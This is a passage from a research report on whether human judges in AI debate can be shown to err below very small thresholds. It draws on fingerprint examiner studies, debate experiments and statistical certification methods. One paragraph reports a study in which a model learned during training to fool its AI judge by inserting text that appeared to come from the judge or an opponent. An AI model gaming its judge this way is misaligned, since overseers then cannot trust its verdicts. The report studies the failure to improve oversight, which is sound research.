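Both studies gave the same pairs to many examiners, so they also show whether errors are random or systematic. About 23 examiners judged each pair in the first study and about 75 judged each different-finger pair in the second, but no two examiners made the same false identification in either study. These errors therefore look like individual slips, and a second examiner who did not know the first one's conclusion would probably have caught them.

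Examiners made the same false exclusions more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In 2011, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of same-finger pairs. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same pair 0.28% of the time (5.3% squared). Ulery and colleagues estimated that this happened 0.85% of the time, which means that a second examiner would repeat about 16% of false exclusions. Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners reproduced 15% of them. A second opinion therefore removes most of these errors, but fewer than it would if they were independent.

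The number of distinct fingerprint pairs tested limits the evidence against false identifications that most examiners would share. None of the 224 different-finger pairs in the first study fooled most examiners, but even if those pairs were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of all such pairs that would is 1.3%. For the second study, which had 151 different-finger pairs, the upper bound is 2.0%.

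### The 2016 council report and its critics

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods and concluded that fingerprint examination was scientifically valid but had a false positive rate that was "substantial and likely to be higher than expected by many jurors". Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) point out in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* that the council based this conclusion on only two studies, one of which had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

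The council reported an upper confidence bound alongside each observed error rate, and the bounds drew most of the attention. For the 2011 study, the council left out inconclusive answers, leaving 6 false identifications and 3,622 correct exclusions. The observed error rate is about 1 in 600, and the upper 95% confidence bound is 0.33%, or 1 in 306.

The other source was the *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. ACE-V is the examiners' usual procedure of analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The study found 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers, which gave an upper bound of 1 in 18. Excluding apparent clerical errors left 7 in 960 and lowered the bound to 1 in 73. Excluding those errors therefore changed the result more than using a bound instead of an estimate did.

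Hendricks and Neumann object that saying the rate "could be as high as 1 in 18 cases" does not show how likely a rate that high is. This objection is fair if a court takes this upper bound as the most plausible error rate, but not if the purpose is to rule out high rates. They also criticize the council for treating the judgments as independent.

Some critics disputed the need for such studies. A response to the council on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, argued against simply banning judgments based on experience and favored having experts state openly the sources and limits of their knowledge. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), the National District Attorneys Association similarly suggested that experience-based methods need no validation studies. The council answered that it was unclear how else anyone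 could test whether such a method works.

In an addendum, PCAST reported that it had received 26 written responses and had asked for any suitable studies it had missed. The Department of Justice had none to add. PCAST also noted that the acceptable error rate depends on context.

### How to count inconclusive answers

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to every question never makes a false identification or a false exclusion. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) compares four ways of scoring such answers. The next table applies them to the full counts from the 2011 study, leaving out latents judged to have no value. Different-finger pairs received 6 identifications, 1,032 inconclusive answers and 3,947 exclusions. Same-finger pairs received 3,703 identifications, 3,875 inconclusive answers and 611 exclusions.

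| Inconclusive answers | False identification rate | False exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 6/4,985 = 0.12% | 611/8,189 = 7.5% |
| Left out | 6/3,953 = 0.15% | 611/4,314 = 14.2% |
| Count as half an error | 522/4,985 = 10.5% | 2,548.5/8,189 = 31.1% |
| Count as errors | 1,038/4,985 = 20.8% | 4,486/8,189 = 54.8% |

The same answers produce false identification rates that differ by a factor of 173, depending on the method of calculation. Leaving out inconclusive answers hardly changes the false identification rate but nearly doubles the false exclusion rate.

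In the bullet comparisons by Monson and colleagues, leaving out inconclusive answers can produce absurd error rates. Some examiners never used fine individual marks to rule out a match, possibly because of laboratory rules, so their only conclusive answers on bullets from different guns were wrong. Their false positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusive answers counted as correct and 100% with them left out.

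Researchers disagree about how to treat inconclusive answers when calculating error rates. A study of handwriting examiners reported 114 false positives in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that the denominator should exclude inconclusive answers, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct decisions, and that his figure was one of several they had published.

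Luby and Kadane propose estimating how much of the variation in inconclusive answers is due to the examiners and how much to the items. If a quarter of all answers are inconclusive, for example, the cause could be two of eight examiners who gave all of them, or one of four items that every examiner found inconclusive. They calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and between items, and count the examiners' portion of the total variance as potential errors.

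For different-finger pairs in the 2011 study, that portion was 15.5%, with latents of no value also counted as inconclusive. Treating 15.5% of these 1,590 inconclusive answers as errors gives a false identification rate of about 4.6%. For bullets from different guns, the portion was 74% among examiners who sometimes ruled out a match based on individual marks. The method can mislead if all examiners are too cautious in the same way, because it then attributes their caution to the items.

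The scoring for debate judges should match what happens when a judge declines to rule. If a second judge takes over, the experimenter can count only wrong rulings as errors and report how often judges decline. If the protocol accepts a step when the judge declines to rule on it, declining to rule on a false step is an error.

### Volunteers, tests and missing answers

Ulery and colleagues acknowledged that they could not draw a representative sample, because nobody has a list of all US latent print examiners. Volunteers may be more confident or more careful than their colleagues, and they may also care about the result. In their recruitment notice for the later study, FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), the organizers told examiners that the study would help "ensure the continued admissibility of fingerprint evidence in court".

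Participants also knew that they were taking a test. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite evidence that examiners may then be more reluctant to declare a match, which would produce a lower rate of false identifications than in casework. They add that participants usually work without time pressure or distracting information about the case, and often examine better prints.

The published error rates may also be too high. Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and they did not test the usual step in which a second examiner must verify every identification. Most participants who answered a survey considered the prints representative of casework. These points make it less certain that the published rates are too low, but they do not show how large the two effects are.

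Blind testing removes one of the problems, which is that examiners know when they are being tested. According to Undark (2026), a forensic laboratory in Houston does this by mixing samples with known answers into real cases. Ulery and colleagues had considered this approach ideal but thought it might not be feasible where examiners handle physical evidence.

Missing answers can bias the results if participants skip the questions they find hardest. In 2011, the researchers excluded only 27 of 16,900 answers from the main test. In the later study, some participants did not finish, and about 1,090 of the 12,480 assigned different-finger comparisons are missing. If participants had erred on 2% of these, ten times the observed rate, the overall error rate would rise from 0.20% to about 0.36%. The organizers limited selective skipping by fixing the order of the pairs, but participants could still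 stop early. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that self-selected participants and missing answers probably make published error rates too low.

### From fingerprints to debate judges

Debate researchers can copy most of the method, including the use of test items with known answers and error bounds that account for grouping. Blind testing should be easier than in a crime laboratory, because an AI developer controls the software that sends steps to judges and can hide test steps among real ones.

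Fingerprint examiners' error rates do not carry over directly to debate judges. Examiners are trained specialists who perform one narrow task, while debate judges would face a much wider range of questions, often with less training. Debate judges might do better or worse, depending on how simple each step is. Even the examiners' observed false identification rate of 0.15% is three times the 0.05% required for an argument with 100 essential judgments, and their false exclusion rate is 150 times that threshold.

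Fingerprint examiners also don't face an opponent who chooses which prints they compare. Database searches do select confusing prints, but they don't adapt to examiners' mistakes. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite tests with false positive rates of 15.9% and 18.1%, depending on the conditions and materials.

The 2011 study suggests which prints a dishonest opponent could choose to cause more errors. Of the five latents that led to false identifications, four came from galvanized metal and had been developed with the same chemical and powder. Such latents made up 18% of the latents in different-finger pairs. If they also accounted for 18% of the comparisons, examiners made false identifications on at least 0.5% of them and on at most 0.06% of the rest. An opponent who always chose such prints could more than triple the average error rate.

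## What published debate experiments measured

In published experiments, people judging debates have been wrong between 12% and 49% of the time. The lowest of these error rates is 240 times the 0.05% threshold for an argument with 100 judgments that must all be right. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether debate helps people more than other kinds of assistance, and none tried to certify judges, but their results include enough counts to calculate upper confidence bounds on the error rates.

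The table covers seven experiments. The earliest, run by the research organization Ought in 2020, is the only one in which judges ruled on separate steps. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimal form of debate, with one short argument for each answer. The bounds are one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds, calculated as if all verdicts were independent.

| Experiment | Task | Judges | Unit scored | Wrong | Upper bound |
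|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Claims about film reviews | At least 4 per step, 1,552 judgments | 49 claims, most with several steps | 21 (42.9%) | 55.6% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Questions about a hidden story | 19 people, who also debated | Whole debates | 16% | Above 16% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Questions about a hidden story | 21 people | 953 verdicts, not all on debates | 161 (16.9%) | 19.0% |
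| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims | About 51 people | 448 whole debates | 134 (29.9%) | 33.7% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery and Lojban | About 96 people | About 384 answers | About 104 (27%) | About 31% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | 369 people | 369 whole debates | 179 (48.5%) | 52.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 92 people | 92 whole debates | 39 (42.4%) | 51.5% |

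The 953 verdicts in the third row include some that people gave after hearing from a single adviser. On debates alone, the error rate was 12%. Adjusting for repeated verdicts by the same person changes the bounds only slightly when errors are this common. In the COVID-19 experiment, for example, participants judged an average of 8.8 debates each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 would raise the bound from 33.7% to 34.4%.

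### Judging steps separately

Ought's experiment is the closest to recursive debate. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, even if it was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Some judges estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. None of the judges saw the review or the rest of the argument.

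The 49 arguments had 207 steps, and an average of 7.5 people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a low percentile, and accepted the step if that percentile exceeded a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. Ought rejected the main claim if any step failed.

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, this procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps failed independently, rejecting half of the true claims would correspond to wrongly rejecting about 15% of their steps (0.85⁴·² ≈ 0.5). Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve wrong rejections, so the judges were not responsible for all of these failures.

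The best setting accepted 1 of the 25 false claims, which gives an upper bound of 17.6% on the false acceptance rate. But it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and judges who rejected everything would have had a smaller upper bound, 11.3%. Ought also chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the results, so 17.6% is not a valid bound for new arguments. It looked for the values that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The same search found a setting with no false acceptances for judges who had seen only the claim, without evidence, although those judges did no better than chance.

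Many of the steps were still difficult. In eight of the nine false acceptances at the first setting, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight of the nine, the steps were too complex. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so could not point out the gap.

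### Judging whole debates

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no significant change in judges' accuracy when they saw arguments and counterarguments about stories hidden from them.

Longer debates with skilled debaters worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most participants belonged to a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over the single adviser. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

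The scoring rule in that experiment encouraged judges to stop while they still had some doubt. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A well-calibrated judge who is 99.5% sure loses an average of 0.045 points to the remaining doubt. Another round costs 0.05 points, so it isn't worth having even if it would certainly reveal the truth. The judge had no incentive to remove a 0.5% chance of error, which is ten times the 0.05% threshold.

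In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI debaters exchanged arguments for three rounds. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Some mistakes came from inattention or accident, so they could also happen on easy questions.

The more recent experiments use different subjects and mostly find higher error rates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Two AI debaters with access to reference sources argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

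Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each and let them consult an AI model. Half also saw the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

A larger experiment by the same researchers, without debate, gave 106 people 48 questions each, along with an AI model's answers, 75% of which were correct. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This suggests that giving judges more time may not remove systematic errors.

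In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people read a debate over which of two suspects had committed a minor crime. Only 190 of 369 chose the right suspect, which is hardly better than guessing. Even people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Besides the 8.6-point effect of manipulative rhetoric, Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap may have arisen because the honest side spoke first in the two easier stories.

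Carro and colleagues asked 92 people about developments such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, as 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. In this experiment, more confident judges were more often right. When the researchers pooled these judges with those from their discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident.

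### Why these error rates cannot certify judges

The observed error rates are far above the 0.05% threshold. The judges made 161 errors in 953 verdicts, which puts the 95% lower confidence bound on the error rate at 14.9%, so chance cannot explain the gap. These judges would also fail the 5% limit for a verdict that depends on a single judgment, and larger samples of the same kind would only measure their error rate more precisely.

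Even perfect results from these samples could not have shown that the error rate was below the 0.05% threshold. If all 369 people in Liu and colleagues' experiment had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 0.81%, or 16 times the threshold. If all 448 verdicts on COVID-19 claims had been right, it would have been 0.67%. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, so collecting the 5,990 error-free verdicts needed to meet the threshold would take about 1,100 hours.

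The only sample close to that size is the 5,088 answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment without debate. If every answer had been right and independent, the bound would be 0.059%. But each person answered 48 questions, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers would raise the bound to about 0.20%. For detecting mistakes that most people share, the sample is only 48 questions, because everyone answered the same ones. If these were a random sample of similar questions and the majority got each one right, up to 6.1% of such questions could still mislead the majority.

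Another obstacle is that all seven experiments scored final answers. Even Ought, whose judges ruled on steps, scored the main claims. A judge can understand every sentence of a debate and still reach the wrong verdict, for instance because the honest debater left out the decisive quotation. Researchers also cannot calculate the step error rate from the verdict error rate without knowing how many steps each verdict depended on. If a verdict is right only when the judge gets every step right, and errors are independent, a verdict error rate of 12% corresponds to a step error rate of 0.64% with 20 steps and 0.13% with 100. None of the experiments on whole debates counted the steps.

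The researchers chose difficult questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions that most of a group of five people had answered wrongly when given only 45 seconds with the story. In its debates, each round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story to the judge. Carro and colleagues looked for unfamiliar topics and wrote false statements meant to sound plausible. Recchia and colleagues wanted questions on which people without the relevant training would do barely better than chance.

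These choices make sense for a study of whether debate helps people with hard problems, but they mean that the error rate depends partly on which questions were selected. If the researchers had included more easy questions, accuracy would have been higher with the same judges. The measured rates could be too high for ordinary steps and too low for the steps that trained debaters would steer toward.

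None of the debaters had trained against the people who judged them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* came closest to testing stronger opponents. Its debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and an AI model picked the one it expected a judge to find most convincing. Selecting arguments this way made AI judges more accurate because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. That is encouraging for debate, but choosing among 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than thousands of rounds of training would.

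*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows that a model can learn during training to fool its judge, although the judge here was an AI model. One of the model's tricks was to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent, which it did in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Adding a real opponent helped only when the opponent's criticism had a word limit. Without the limit, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticism and soon won almost every debate.

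The judge's abilities and the source of the questions stayed the same throughout that experiment. The judge's error rate changed because the debaters had changed, so an upper bound measured before training would not have held later. No experiment in the table tested whether people are harder or easier to exploit than this judge.

In some of these experiments, mistakes in the reference answers would make an error rate of 0.05% impossible to measure even if the judges were perfect. Doubts about the reference answer affected 8 of Ought's 21 judge errors. In three of the nine false acceptances, the claim was not necessarily false, and in five of the twelve wrong rejections, the claim's truth was ambiguous. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. A few wrong reference answers matter little when comparing two kinds of assistance,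 because they affect the results for both.

Statistical significance does not help either, because the tests compare averages. Carro and colleagues' p-value of 0.028 is evidence that accuracy rose after the debate, but a rise from 90% to 95%, or from 20% to 30%, could produce an equally small p-value with suitable sample sizes. Recchia and colleagues planned their main experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four correct answers out of 48. That improvement is a sensible target for a comparison, but it is more than 150 times as large as an error rate of 0.05%.

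An average can also hide a weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 51.4% of verdicts were right in ordinary debates and 51.5% in debates with manipulative rhetoric. The researchers gave the rhetoric to the honest side about as often as to the dishonest side, so its effects canceled out in the average. A trained dishonest debater would use it only to argue for the wrong answer. Averages also hide differences between questions. Among the 242 people whose explanations Liu and colleagues analyzed, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

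### Simple questions and fair comparisons

These results do not refute a low error rate on simple steps. The researchers made their questions hard so that assistance could improve judges' accuracy. A person who misjudges an ambiguous detective story may still be very reliable at the small checks that recursive debate is meant to produce, such as whether a contract contains a certain word.

Liu and colleagues' experiment happens to include an easy question. After giving a verdict, participants chose which of four events had happened in the story, such as a necklace going missing or someone canceling a meeting. The researchers excluded only two of the 400 people who finished for failing this check, an error rate of 0.5%. In nearly the same group, 48.5% of the verdicts were wrong, about a hundred times the error rate on the easy question. With two errors in 400, the upper bound on the error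 rate is still about 1.6%. These people had also passed an earlier test of the instructions, and nobody was trying to mislead them about what had happened.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), which studies web search by AI systems and not debate, provides another error rate for small checks. One person who knew the tasks well assessed answers against lists of detailed criteria, and the researchers compared these assessments with those of an automated judge. They investigated the disagreements and found that the person had been wrong on 27 of 720 checks, or 3.75%, with an upper bound of 5.1% if we treat the checks as independent. The true number of mistakes may be higher, since the comparison could not reveal mistakes that the person and the automated judge both made.

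Both figures are lower than any error rate in the table, which supports the idea that judges are more reliable on simpler tasks. However, 0.5% is 10 times the 0.05% threshold, and 3.75% is 75 times it. One figure comes from a memory question and the other from a single person, so both are weak evidence about steps in a debate. Ought's results show that breaking up an argument doesn't automatically produce simple steps.

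The experiments were designed to test whether debate makes judges more accurate, and they provide much better evidence on that question than on very small error rates. Three of them found that judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than with a single adviser: 84% against 74%, 88% against 78%, and 70.1% against 60.0%. These results agree even though the debaters were people in one experiment and AI models in the other two, and the subjects ranged from fiction to medicine. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose after a debate but not after a conversation with a single adviser.

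In all four of these comparisons, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real AI model usually gives the answer it considers most likely, and if it is right 75% of the time, people can reach 75% accuracy by always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which a method of this kind had beaten such an adviser. But people who always agree with the model do not supervise it, because they accept all of its mistakes. Experimenters testing whether debate improves supervision should therefore report how often judges catch the model's errors, as well as their overall accuracy.

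In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the probability given to the correct answer varied much more between questions than between people. On the log-odds scale, its standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was almost nine times as large. If debate steps behave similarly, a certification test with many judges but few questions would miss most of the variation. Liu and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, with only four stories. Even if the majority had judged each one correctly, the upper bound on the share of such stories that mislead the majority would still be 53%.

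The published error rates are direct evidence that single non-expert judges who decide a whole debate exceed even a 5% error threshold on questions like these, with the debaters and instructions used so far. This is a stronger finding than a failure to certify that their error rate is below the threshold. A majority vote might correct some errors, but the panels tested so far were still wrong in more than a third of cases.

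## Whether other evidence can replace large samples

A zero-error test of a 0.05% threshold takes 5,990 independent human judgments, more than any published debate experiment has collected. Statisticians and engineers have several methods for drawing conclusions about rare failures from smaller samples. Each replaces the missing judgments with an assumption, and most of these assumptions are hard to defend for human judges.

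### Prior knowledge about the judges

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how likely different error rates seemed before the test. One convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and B. After n error-free judgments, the probability that the judge error rate exceeds ε is then

(1 − ε)ᴮ⁺ⁿ.

If B is 1, all error rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely at the start, and certifying that the rate is below 0.05% takes 5,989 judgments, one fewer than the ordinary test. If B is 3,000, the experimenter starts out 78% sure that the rate is below 0.05% and needs only 2,990 judgments, because the prior takes the place of about 3,000 more.

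Few experimenters could justify the exact shape of such a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the result. In the basic version that Salako and Zhao describe, the assessor has confidence θ that the error rate is no higher than a goal g, which is stricter than ε. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above ε, where bad judges are hardest to detect. After n error-free judgments, the confidence that the rate is within the threshold is

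θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ).

The table applies this to a threshold of 0.05% and a goal of 0.005%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.005% | Error-free judgments for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8,983 |
| 50% | 6,542 |
| 75% | 4,101 |
| 90% | 1,661 |

The method reduces the number of judgments needed only if the assessor starts out more than 56% confident that the judges meet the stricter goal. Software engineers can sometimes defend such a belief. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in a thousand, partly because the developers had to follow a strict safety standard. Debate judges have no comparable record. Fingerprint examiners made false identifications in 0.15% of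 comparisons, and judges in debate experiments were wrong at least 12% of the time, so even 50% confidence in an error rate as low as 0.005% would be hard to justify.

The method can also include doubts about whether the judgments are independent. Suppose the assessor gives probability φ to the possibility that errors tend to follow errors. In the worst case, the judgments are either all right or all wrong, so thousands of them reveal no more than the first one did. If we ignore the opposite possibility, that errors tend to be spread out, the confidence becomes

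θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + φ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − ε)ⁿ).

The term φ(1 − ε) is the only one that does not shrink as n grows. With θ at 75% and φ at 5%, confidence peaks at 90% after about 7,200 error-free judgments and falls to 55% by 50,000. With φ at 1%, confidence reaches 95% after about 4,880 judgments, compared with 4,101 when the assessor has no doubts.

More good results can lower confidence, because a faulty test would also produce a very long perfect record. Salako and Zhao mention unusually easy tests and scoring that misses failures. In a debate experiment, the questions could be too easy, or the reference answers could contain the same mistakes as the judgments.

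The worst prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that a system's next m uses will all succeed. If an assessor is 75% sure that the judge error rate is at most 0.005%, then by their method 200 error-free judgments make it at least 95% probable that the next 100 will all be right. The worst prior for this claim puts the remaining 25% at an error rate of about 0.45%, rather than just above 0.05%.

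This result would be enough for one argument with 100 judgments that must all be right, but not for long-term use. If the judges' error rate were 0.45%, 36% of such arguments would contain at least one mistake.

### Leaving fewer questions to people

If a program can check some questions without error, people need to be accurate only on the rest. Let w be the share of questions left to human judges. The overall error rate is w times the human error rate, so the human threshold is

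ε / w.

Suppose a program checks 90% of questions, such as whether a quotation appears in a document or a sum is correct. People can then err on 1% of the remaining questions and still meet an overall threshold of 0.1%. Showing that they meet it takes 299 error-free judgments instead of 2,995. For an overall threshold of 0.05%, it takes 598 instead of 5,990.

Ray and Thakkar use this approach to measure how often software fails. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only if its input is 50 or more, and 99.43% of inputs are smaller. A solver, a program that analyzes all possible inputs at once, proves that every smaller input is safe. The testers then sample only the remaining 0.57%, so each test is about 175 times as informative as one on a random input. To show that the monitor fails on at most 0.05% of all inputs, they would need 33 failure-free tests in that region.

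The calculation requires the testers to know how common each kind of input is. Ray and Thakkar assume a known distribution, but in a debate the debaters influence it. Suppose the judges err on 1% of the questions left to them. If dishonest debaters raise the share of those questions from 10% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A protocol can prevent this by limiting how many human judgments each argument may depend on. If the limit is ten, then by the union bound an error rate of 0.5% per judgment keeps the risk of a wrong verdict to at most 5%. This holds for any questions the debaters choose, as long as the judges' error rate on them is no higher than 0.5%.

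Mistakes in the mechanical checks also count toward the overall error rate. If the program is wrong on 0.05% of its 90%, people can be wrong on at most 0.55% of the rest under an overall threshold of 0.1%, and the test needs 544 judgments instead of 299. The questions that a program cannot check are also probably harder than average. Judges who err on 2% of questions about the relevance of evidence would not meet even the 1% threshold.

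### Sampling hard questions more often

An experimenter who suspects that most errors occur on certain questions can ask those questions more often than they normally arise, then correct for the imbalance. This is called importance sampling. Let μ(x) be the probability of question x in actual use and q(x) its probability in the experiment. With eᵢ equal to 1 if judgment i is wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

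p̂ = (1/n) Σ eᵢ · μ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and judges err on 5% of the hard questions and none of the rest. The true error rate is 0.05%. The experimenter draws 1,000 hard questions and 1,000 easy ones, so each hard question has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The judges make about 50 errors, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02/2,000, or 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 judgments for the same precision.

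This gives a good estimate but does not establish that the judges' error rate is below the 0.05% threshold. The 1,000 error-free judgments on easy questions give an upper confidence bound of 0.30% for that group, six times the threshold. A single error among them would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, because each easy question has a weight of 1.98. To rule out a rate above the threshold, the experimenter must already have good reason to believe that judges almost never err on easy questions.

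Overlooking one kind of question can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that a further 0.5% of questions are of a kind that everyone gets wrong, so the true error rate is 0.55%. If the experiment leaves these questions out, the estimate stays at 0.05% however many judgments the experimenter collects. If the experiment includes them but draws them only once in 10,000 times, a sample of 2,000 contains none of them 82% of the time, and the estimate is again about 0.05%. When one does appear, its weight of 50 adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. The estimator is correct on average, but in most experiments it gives about one-eleventh of the true error rate.

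Researchers have had more success with language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates unsafe versions of a model, samples harmful outputs from them, and reweights those outputs to estimate how often the original model would produce them. The method could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It works because researchers can calculate how likely each model is to produce a given output. They cannot make a careless copy of a human judge and do the same calculation. Even for language models, Parulekar and Liu warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that estimates for the rarest failures can fall to zero or be systematically wrong.

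Another technique estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. They tested a sample of prompts, kept those with the most extreme results, generated similar prompts, and repeated the process. Multiplying together the shares of prompts that passed each stage gave an estimate of the final event's probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

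For human judges, the stages could be levels of doubt. Suppose judges are less than 90% sure on a tenth of questions, less than 75% sure on a tenth of those, and less than 60% sure on a tenth of those. If they get half of the final group wrong, the error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. With 200 questions at each stage, the experiment would take about 800 judgments.

The calculation misses every error that judges make with confidence, and such errors were common in Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories. The result would also apply only to the experimenter's distribution of questions. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions, and they advise against treating these estimates as rates for real use.

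### An AI model in place of the judge

AI models can produce thousands of judgments at little cost. If a model could predict when people make mistakes, a small human sample might be enough to correct its predictions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for certifying language models. People check a small sample of a model's answers, and an AI evaluator checks both that sample and a much larger one. The small sample shows how often the evaluator catches real failures (its detection rate, t) and how often it flags good answers (its false alarm rate, f).

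If the true failure rate is exactly at the threshold ε, the evaluator flags a share

α′ = f + (t − f)ε

of all answers. The model passes if the flagged share in the large sample is below

α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/N + ε²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − ε)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

N is the size of the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers that people found in the small sample. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large sample. The other two account for uncertainty about t and f, so the test becomes stricter when people have checked few answers.

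The method can help when failures are common. Suppose the threshold is 25%, t is 95%, f is 5%, and people have checked 100 answers while the AI evaluator has checked 10,000. The model passes if the evaluator flags less than 23.8% of its answers. A model with a true failure rate of 20% passes about 64% of the time, compared with 30% if the experimenter uses only the 100 human checks.

Applying the test to debate judges would require an AI model that predicts which questions people will get wrong. At very low error rates, its false alarms would far outnumber the real errors. Suppose it detects 95% of judges' errors and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 1% of questions if the judges are perfect and 1.047% if their error rate is 0.05%. To tell these apart, the experimenter must know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. With 5,000 human judgments for calibration,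 the standard error of the estimated false alarm rate is 0.14 points, about three times the difference between the two flagging rates.

Even with unlimited AI predictions, calibration would require about 121,000 human judgments to give perfect judges a 50% chance of passing. The ordinary zero-error test requires 5,990, and perfect judges always pass it.

Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which the AI evaluator makes the test more powerful than human checks alone. If the judges' true error rate is half the 0.05% threshold, an evaluator that detects 95% of errors must raise no more than one false alarm in about 5,600 correct judgments. If the true rate is a tenth of the threshold, the evaluator must detect more than 99% of errors even if it never raises a false alarm. These figures are approximate because Feng and colleagues warn that their formulas may lose precision when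 failures are rare.

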